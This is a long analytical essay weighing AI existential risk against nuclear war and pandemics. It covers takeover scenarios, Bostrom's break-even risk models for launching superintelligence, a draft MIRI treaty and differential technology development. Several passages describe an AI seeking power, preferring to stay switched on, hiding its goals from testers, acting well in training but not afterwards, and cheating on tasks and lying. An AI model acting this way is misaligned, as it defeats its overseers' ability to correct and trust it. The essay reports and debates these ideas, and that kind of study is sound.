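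In the research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports a better objection from Seth Baum, that modern civilization has weaknesses early humans didn't have. A society that depends on power grids and global trade might cope worse with a huge eruption than scattered bands of hunters did.

The case for ranking AI above other man-made dangers rests on how hard it is to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over five billion people could die, mostly of famine, after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Other modellers expect less smoke and fewer deaths. Even under the worse estimate, around three billion people would survive. Epidemics may have killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but a disease that killed 99.9% of people worldwide would still leave eight million alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of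 no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause extinction. Climate change also looks very unlikely to cause extinction directly, though some researchers complain that the worst cases have been studied too little.

Engineered organisms are the hardest risk to rank below AI. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If so, living somewhere remote would protect people much less than it does against an ordinary disease.

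### Why an AI takeover might be permanent

Forecasters often argue similarly that some people would survive an AI takeover, because they live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* answers that it wouldn't need to, because a superintelligence in control of the world could expand its industry very quickly, with side effects that would reach everyone. It might cover the land with factories and power plants, heat the planet with their waste, or take most of the sun's energy. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and immune systems can fight a virus, but this growth would stop only when it ran out of matter and energy. The AI could also destroy any group that began to rebuild, since that group might become a threat.

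AISafety.info lists several assumptions that this outcome depends on. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, fail to give it acceptable goals, and fail to control it or stop it partway. The AI must also have almost no concern for humans. If it had even a slight concern, it might leave them somewhere to live, though its rule would still be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* disagrees, arguing that killing everyone would be difficult even for AI and that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns. That difficulty is a real obstacle for an AI limited to today's weapons, but much less of one for an AI that controls the world's industry and has unlimited time. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an AI could reach that position.

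*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a scenario model from 2023, assumes that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work, by 2070. Under its guessed probabilities, humanity would fail to recover from about 63% of catastrophes in which people lose control of AI, compared with about 36% of other AI-related catastrophes, such as a nuclear war that AI helps to start. The second kind is more common in the model, so each kind adds about 6 percentage points of existential risk. Rejecting the loss-of-control scenarios entirely would therefore still leave about half the risk.

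### Timing, neglect and current supporters

A nearby danger leaves less time to prepare. If all of Ord's 10% risk from AI fell within a single decade, the risk would be about 1% a year during that decade, compared with 0.001% a year for nuclear war. The annual risk from AI would then be a thousand times that from nuclear war, rather than a hundred times when both are measured over the century.

The claim that AI risk is neglected is weaker than it was. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, received over $600 million. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk, withdrew. But supporters of the claim mean that AI risk is neglected relative to its size. If AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, work on AI risk could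 get fifty times as much funding and still be underfunded relative to the danger.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement doesn't rank AI above the other risks, so signing it doesn't show that someone thinks AI is the largest existential risk and should come first.

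Some insiders are now much more pessimistic. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. CNA reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher there, personally estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Hubinger considers current models low-risk. His estimate is still considerably more pessimistic than Ord's, because it covers only extinction and a period one-tenth as long.

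Other experts reject the ranking. Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that an escaped virus worried him far more than an escaped AI. But Etzioni was talking about events that kill millions, and someone could agree with him about those and still think AI is more likely than a virus to cause extinction.

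### Would an AI try to take over?

The argument is weakest on this question. Thorstad examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs as follows. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that have bad goals but still look useful. Some agents with bad goals will seek power over people, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

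The middle steps rest largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough. Money would help most people reach their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The argument works only if AI agents would want power so much that they would accept the permanent ruin of humanity to get it.

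Training often instils the wrong goal, which is one reason to expect such agents. For example, an AI rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that these failures involve simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

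That test is weak evidence because, as Thorstad acknowledges, an AI that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide it. Ord had already said in the 2024 talk that the problem was no longer teaching AI about ethics but getting it to care.

There is also a mathematical argument that an AI would tend to prefer staying on. Suppose switching it off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three. If its values are assigned to the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. Thorstad objects that training doesn't assign values at random. A decent person has far more ways to commit a crime than to help a stranger, but that doesn't make them likely to commit one.

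Thorstad also modifies the example by replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states, where the AI counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, most AIs would choose to go there. So either engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting options is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney models agents that maximize expected value by their own standards, and proves that many situations can't be ranked by how much power they offer. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we can't predict which of two such situations it will choose. But near-absolute power lets an agent bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most such agents would pursue it unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would greatly set back their goals.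 So the argument is much stronger for an AI that could realistically dominate the world than for one among many rivals. Tarsney leaves open how hard it will be to give AI good goals.

An AI that sought power might still fail to get it. CNA's commentator argues that intelligence isn't power, and that courts, planning rules and protesters would obstruct an AI that tried to cover the planet with factories. These obstacles are less reassuring if the AI could copy itself, persuade people and conceal its plans instead of asking permission.

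Sceptics can turn such doubts into a number by multiplying the probabilities of each step. They might assume a 50% chance of AGI this century, then a 10% chance that it gains enough power to dominate people, a 10% chance that it has a motive to, and a 10% chance that its rule is permanent. The result is 1 in 2,000, which is two hundred times lower than Ord's figure and below his figure for nuclear war. This estimate depends heavily on how the steps are divided. Someone else might give AGI an 80% chance and see a 10% chance that many AI systems together have both the motive and the means. If they also expect the systems' rule to last, they get about 8%.

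Thorstad shows that the leading arguments don't prove that AI will seek catastrophic power, but the danger could still be fairly likely. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI would have to fall a hundredfold to match his estimate for nuclear war. It is easier to defend Thorstad's more modest conclusion that governments and donors should want better arguments before treating AI as their leading concern.

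### From the largest risk to the first priority

Even if AI is the largest risk, reducing it may not be overwhelmingly important. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk often weaken the case for reducing it, because a species in constant danger can expect a shorter future, so there is less to gain by protecting it.

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive 0.8/0.2 = 4 more centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the risk is only 2% in every century, halving this century's risk raises the expectation from 49 to 49.5. The gain is half a century either way, so someone who thinks the risk is high has no more reason to reduce it than someone who thinks it is low.

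The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% a century after this century. Halving a 20% risk now then adds about 100 expected centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds about 10. Ord hopes for such a future, which he calls existential security. AI fits the assumption fairly well, because much of its risk comes from a single transition. But nuclear war and engineered pandemics would also have to become and stay rare, and surviving the arrival of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that.

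## The view that AI's benefits justify accepting a large risk

A person can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still want somebody to build it. Bostrom makes the case for this position in his 2026 paper on timing, which surprised some readers because his earlier work did so much to draw attention to existential risk. His argument depends on how much people alive today could gain and how soon they will die otherwise, not on a low estimate of the danger. A simpler argument is that AI is humanity's best defence against pandemics, climate change and other threats.

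### The surgery analogy

The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy has no safe option. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. This differs from Russian roulette, where even a one-in-six chance of death is not worth taking because refusing to play is safe. Whether to operate, and when, depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

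Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom, who cites 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario everyone dies at about the same time and humanity ends, whereas without advanced AI people die one after another, as they always have, and their children carry on. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to stay alive, but a great deal to someone who wants humanity to continue.

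Bostrom also considers threats to humanity as a whole, and thinks a superintelligence with good goals could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. But such threats reduce the life expectancy of people now alive much less than ordinary causes of death do. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Adding a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone raises this to 2.6% and shortens the average by about a year and a half. So the surgery argument depends mainly on whether AI would cure ageing and disease.

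### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Calling the probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

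(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate, average remaining life is 1/m, so a person can expect q₀/m₀ without superintelligence and (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ with it. Launching is better if

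x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. In the first example, q₀ and q₁ are equal, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400, so the break-even risk is again 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to cure, m₁ is 1/60 and the break-even risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as highly as one next year. Bostrom's later models allow for people who care less about the distant future, often by using a discount rate of 3% a year. Applying that rate here means adding 0.03 to both m₀ and m₁.

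| Result of a successful launch | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, same quality of life | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice the quality | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years, same quality of life | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice the quality | 67% | 58% |

Reluctance to gamble makes less difference. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance by giving each extra year less value than the one before. Using a typical figure from health economics, he values a life of L years at L^0.74, which lowers the 97% only to about 93%.

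These are still very high risks to accept. Ord's 2020 figures imply a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if people build superintelligence, which is below every number in the table except the 15%. Someone could therefore share Ord's view of the danger, care only about people now alive, and still expect them to gain from an immediate launch.

The comparison isn't exact, because x is the chance that everyone dies, while Ord also counts a permanent loss of control that leaves survivors. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with bad goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher, perhaps 100% on the model's assumptions. That limit would be too high if the survivors lived under permanent oppression, because the model gives failure a value of zero and some people would consider such a life worse than death.

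### Why the old, the sick and the poor might prefer speed

If superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life, older people would break even at a higher risk of death because they have fewer years to lose. An 80-year-old who expects to live eight more years would break even at a risk of 20/28, or 71%. A 20-year-old who expects to live 60 more would break even at 20/80, or 25%.

People also differ in how long they can wait. Someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying has only a 35% chance of surviving a ten-year delay, whereas someone with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 99% chance. A healthy young person can wait while researchers make AI safer, but a very sick person probably can't. Poor people whose lives are hard have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it brings abundance, even if they aren't close to death. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries also have fewer years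 left in which to wait, on average, even though they are younger, because the difference in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

Bostrom uses prioritarianism to consider whose interests a government should favour. This is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If the old, sick and poor are the worst off, prioritarianism favours an earlier launch than adding up everyone's expected years of life would.

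But it isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young, since they have already had more years even though they have fewer left. Bostrom prefers to compare people's total lifespans, not the years they have already lived. If two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 without a treatment, and there is only one dose, he doesn't think the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest total lifespans, since younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

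Another possibility is that about 70 years makes a full life and anything beyond it adds little. On that view, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

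The argument is stronger for the old and sick than for the poor. A poor person gains from superintelligence only if its benefits reach them, and the calculation assumes that everyone gets the longer life. Bostrom acknowledges that the countries and people who build superintelligence might benefit more than others, but leaves this question aside. The claim that speed helps the poor therefore rests on an unsupported hope that governments and companies would share the gains.

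### AI as a defence against other catastrophes

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate in 2023, the computer scientist calls AI "a critical part of our response to known risks" such as climate change and pandemics. He cites ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps scientists understand weather and climate, and expects AI to dramatically speed up the response to pandemics. He says anyone who studies how AI might increase some catastrophic risks should also model how it reduces others.

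Metavert's *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, a reply to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, adds asteroids and supervolcanoes to the list of threats AI could reduce. It argues that not pursuing advanced AI is the greater existential risk. The investor Marc Andreessen, writing for his firm a16z, predicts that AI advisers will help commanders make better decisions and greatly reduce deaths in war.

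Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of how common the argument is. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026 into conclusions and the reasons for them. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic. Five guests argued, in six separate chains of reasoning, that AI would protect humanity from existential threats. Twice as many were optimistic because they saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. One podcast's guests aren't a representative sample, but the argument seems to be familiar without being the main reason for optimism.

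The researchers summarize it in four steps:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, climate change and other dangers threaten humanity's existence.
2. Advanced AI could identify these threats and neutralize or solve them.
3. By adding to human intelligence, AI could help with problems that are beyond people today.
4. AI is therefore more likely to help humanity avoid destroying itself than to destroy it.

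The last step doesn't follow from the others, which concern what AI could do. An AI that could stop an engineered pandemic might also be able to start one. The conclusion requires estimating the danger from AI and comparing it with the danger AI would remove.

Ng estimates that the danger is close to zero. He multiplies a 0.1% chance that a leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to notice or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to succeed. The result is one in ten million per century. He offers these figures to illustrate the method, but he does believe that the risk is vanishingly small. Earlier, in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, he wrote that he didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction.

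The second number looks much too low. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that makes one of them dangerous may also be present in the others, which would make them less useful for guarding against it. In any case, Ng thinks there is hardly any risk, so his position differs from that of Bostrom, who is prepared to accept a large risk for the sake of the benefits.

The argument is harder to make for someone who thinks the risk from AI is higher. The dangers other than AI in Ord's 2020 list add up to roughly a 9% chance of existential catastrophe over a century, while his figures imply a 20% risk from building superintelligence. Even if superintelligence eliminated all the other dangers, it would add more risk than it removed. Preventing asteroid impacts would contribute almost nothing to the reduction, since the natural risk is so small. The defender's best answer is to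 consider a longer period, because background risk would keep accumulating for centuries, while much of the risk from AI comes once. How much AI would reduce the other dangers is a separate question, and the answer may differ for pandemics and nuclear war.

### Future generations

Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk, compared with 11% for values. The dispute over Bostrom's paper is unusual because many of his critics accept the arithmetic but object to what he chose to count.

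The calculation is based on the person-affecting view, so it gives future generations no weight, which makes a large difference to the result. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself argued from the impersonal view that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

One reader on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill others to live longer. The reader added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his considered position. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present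 citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

The reader agreed that governments favour the present, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. Politicians would surely regard worldwide infertility as a disaster, even if everyone now alive lived happily. This seems right, so Bostrom's defence justifies studying the person-affecting view, but not treating 97%, or even 33%, as a risk that society should be willing to run.

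The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the paper is dangerous for this reason. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one would be that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Häggström says Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the discussion of future generations to a later paper that may never appear.

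Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Yet he sums up its practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause before full deployment. When another critic, Jan Kulveit, predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

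### Killing some people so that others live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die when someone launches superintelligence. A forum reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as good as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

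Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises. He said that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading, because the model leaves out considerations such as how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that killing some people and sparing others would also produce extremely unequal outcomes.

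The difference between killing and allowing progress is real, but it helps a bystander more than a company that builds the AI. The first part of the reply is weaker, because the paper lists these thresholds under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". More elaborate models don't remove the problem either. In one of Bostrom's models, if the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 5% a year, the best choice is to wait about nine years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

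Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. Requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, which even Häggström considers excessive, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would think it crazy to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. This is his guess, not a survey result, but it points to a gap between what people want and what the model includes.

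Kulveit had raised a similar objection on the forum, and Bostrom replied that studying an operation's advantages and risks can help a patient choose without taking the choice away. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but the world's situation differs from the patient's because a few companies and governments could launch superintelligence without asking anyone else.

### Slow cures and other ways to save lives

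In the go/no-go model, the death rate drops as soon as the launch succeeds, but real treatments take time to develop, test and distribute. Bostrom himself doubts that AI slightly short of the human level would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. His formula includes no such delay for superintelligence, presumably because he expects it to work much faster.

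If people value distant years as much as near ones, a 20-year delay in the cures would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to 95%. With a 3% discount rate, the same delay would lower it from 44% to about 21%, very close to the risk implied by Ord's figures. A delay would also weaken the claim that speed helps the old and sick most, because someone with a 10% chance of dying each year has only about a 12% chance of surviving 20 years.

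Critics also object that launching now and never launching are not the only options, since society could build superintelligence later, after more work on safety. Bostrom agrees that the more realistic choice is when to launch. Most of his paper consists of models for finding the best date, and in these models it is often best to wait months or a few years.

Society might also save many of the same lives without superintelligence. Forum readers complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to slow ageing by other means within a few decades. He does say that if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. He considers such a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away.

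One podcast guest in the study by Koçak and colleagues went further and argued that narrow AI systems, which are easier to check and control, could solve valuable problems without superintelligence. If narrow AI and ordinary research could provide the 20 extra years in Bostrom's more modest example, superintelligence would add nothing and the break-even risk would be zero. Superintelligence could justify a large risk only if it did something they couldn't, such as stopping ageing altogether.

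## The view that advanced AI should wait until protections exist

Many people who expect great benefits from AI still want superintelligence to come later. Some would halt work on it until researchers know how to control it. Others would put protections such as vaccines, air filters and secure software in place before developing the technologies that make them necessary. The two views are compatible, but their supporters disagree about whether a ban could last and whether defences would be enough without one.

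### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI is built with anything like today's methods and understanding, the default outcome is that people lose control of it. They don't say that safe superintelligence is impossible.

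The argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well in the cases they test. They don't write the model's goals into it, and nobody can read the numbers well enough to tell what goals it has. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. A superintelligence might likewise behave well in training and pursue something else once it had other options. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone, so the method would have to work on the first real attempt.

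MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which presents a draft treaty. They point out that developers haven't solved problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users still trick models into giving answers that companies try to block, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. These failures show that control is imperfect, but not that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking also apply here.

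People can support a halt without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify one, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, though most put it lower. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

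### The asymmetry between extinction and delay

Extinction would cancel every benefit of AI. A delay only postpones the benefits, at least for those who live to see them. On the impersonal view this makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose superintelligence would bring a good future lasting 10,000 years, but building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction. Waiting 50 years costs 0.5% of that future. If x is the risk after the wait, waiting is better when

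(1 − x) × 9,950 > 0.9 × 10,000

This is true if x is below about 9.5%. So a 50-year delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, and an even smaller reduction would be enough if the future could last longer.

The argument is much weaker on the person-affecting view because people who die during those 50 years never receive the benefits. It also has a limit on the impersonal view, because other dangers could destroy humanity's future during the delay. Ord's estimates for all the other dangers total roughly 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. If superintelligence would have removed all of that danger, the delay has to cut AI risk roughly in half to be worthwhile. It might do so, but the asymmetry alone doesn't settle whether the delay is worthwhile.

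### A draft treaty

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and each would have a veto over its decisions. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The main terms are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 require approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs are free.
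- People may go on using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must move them to monitored sites within 120 days.
- Governments must outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Members may respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes, including against countries that never signed.

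The training limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025.

The ban on research is the most unusual term, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it. They include it because better algorithms would undermine the limit on computation. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. But the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. After three more years at that rate it would be 27 times lower, and the same chips could reach in about a month the level of ability that now takes them two years.

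The agreement has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues expect that meeting these conditions could take decades, whereas Anthropic postponed its next training run in November 2026 by six weeks or more. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign.

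### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the modern idea of differential technological development, which is that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that governments could completely ban any technology with large commercial potential, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. In biology, this approach meant promoting vaccines, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early precedent in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

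Bostrom's 2014 book went further and conjectured that if research doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can offer. As the EA Forum article *Differential technological development* explains, the order in which they arrive matters even if this is true, because a society that will one day have both a poison and its antidote is better off getting the antidote first.

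Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) gave the principle a more practical form in *Differential technology development*, written for governments that fund and regulate research, and for philanthropists and companies. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent, where governments reduced a danger partly by promoting a safer substitute. To apply the principle, officials must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

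Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expanded the idea into a broad programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. The programme covers sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security and tools that help people judge what is true. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without trusting a powerful central authority. In early 2025 he added, as a fallback, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

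Writers disagree about where superintelligence belongs in the order of development. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies to promote, arguing that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that having it early would reduce other risks. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects few people would now put it on the list, though he finds it plausible that defenders will eventually have to use it.

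### An example: filters before design tools

Suppose AI tools that can design new viruses will one day be cheap and widely available. A government that follows differential development would first install air filters in public buildings, test sewage and air for unfamiliar pathogens, and build factories that can make new vaccines quickly.

These defences reinforce one another. If each carrier of a hypothetical virus infects three other people after five days, the number of new cases triples every five days. Starting from one person, it reaches 3^12, or about 530,000, after 60 days. If filters halve transmission, each carrier infects 1.5 people, and the number after 60 days is 1.5^12, or about 130.

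Now suppose monitoring detects the virus on day 30 and a vaccine is ready 70 days later. Without filters, the virus would have spread through most of the world by then. With filters, there would be about 3,300 new cases every five days, few enough for doctors to vaccinate each patient's contacts. If detection took a month longer, the number would be about 38,000. Real epidemics don't grow this evenly and filters do nothing outdoors, but moderate protection early on can greatly reduce the number of cases later.

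Installing defences before design tools become widely available avoids a dangerous gap. If those tools brought a 1% chance of a catastrophic release each year, a society that took ten years to install its defences would face nearly a 10% chance of one in the meantime. Filters are a particularly good investment because they work against most airborne germs, including ones nobody has anticipated.

### Specialised AI as a substitute

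Supporters of delay also expect specialised AI, such as systems that predict protein shapes, to provide much of the benefit without superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore allow exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe, sometimes above the general limit on training. Existing models would also stay in use, so a halt would give up less than critics might suppose.

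It is uncertain how much benefit would be lost by building only specialised AI systems until protections exist. Such systems have helped scientists with well-defined problems, but a cure for ageing might require an AI that can direct a whole field of research. Specialisation also makes an AI takeover less likely, but it doesn't reduce other dangers, such as models that can design viruses.

### Nielsen's objection

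Nielsen favours building defences but doubts that anyone can separate protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he argues that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. The overlap is even greater in biology. A researcher who wants a virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells has to learn how viruses spread and evade the immune system, and a terrorist could use the same knowledge.

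Safeguards on the models themselves don't remove the problem. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. But they released the model and its training code openly, so someone could train it further on the missing viruses. Companies that develop gene therapies have a good commercial reason to do so. Another team spent only a few hundred dollars making an open language model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

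Nielsen thinks even alignment work can backfire. Training chatbots on human feedback began as safety research, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which intensified the race to build stronger AI. He argues that an obedient superintelligence would still uncover dangerous knowledge, and that some military or company would build one with fewer restrictions. If he is right, superintelligence would be dangerous even if Yudkowsky and Soares's control problem were solved, which partly supports the case for a halt.

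The objection is strong against attempts to sort knowledge, but weaker against attempts to sort equipment. An air filter, for example, removes particles without teaching anyone how to make a virus. Nielsen similarly notes that by 2014 Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety measures such as better materials, building codes and alarms, none of which depended on making matches safe. Some equipment is harder to classify. A missile shield might tempt its owner to strike first, and an attacker could use a vaccine to protect its own side. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective, and recommends that independent evaluators keep reviewing such judgements.

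### Should a country race?

In 2024 a US commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. People who favour racing to build it often accept that AI is dangerous but fear that a rival will build AGI first. They expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They also argue that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI would slow safety work as well.

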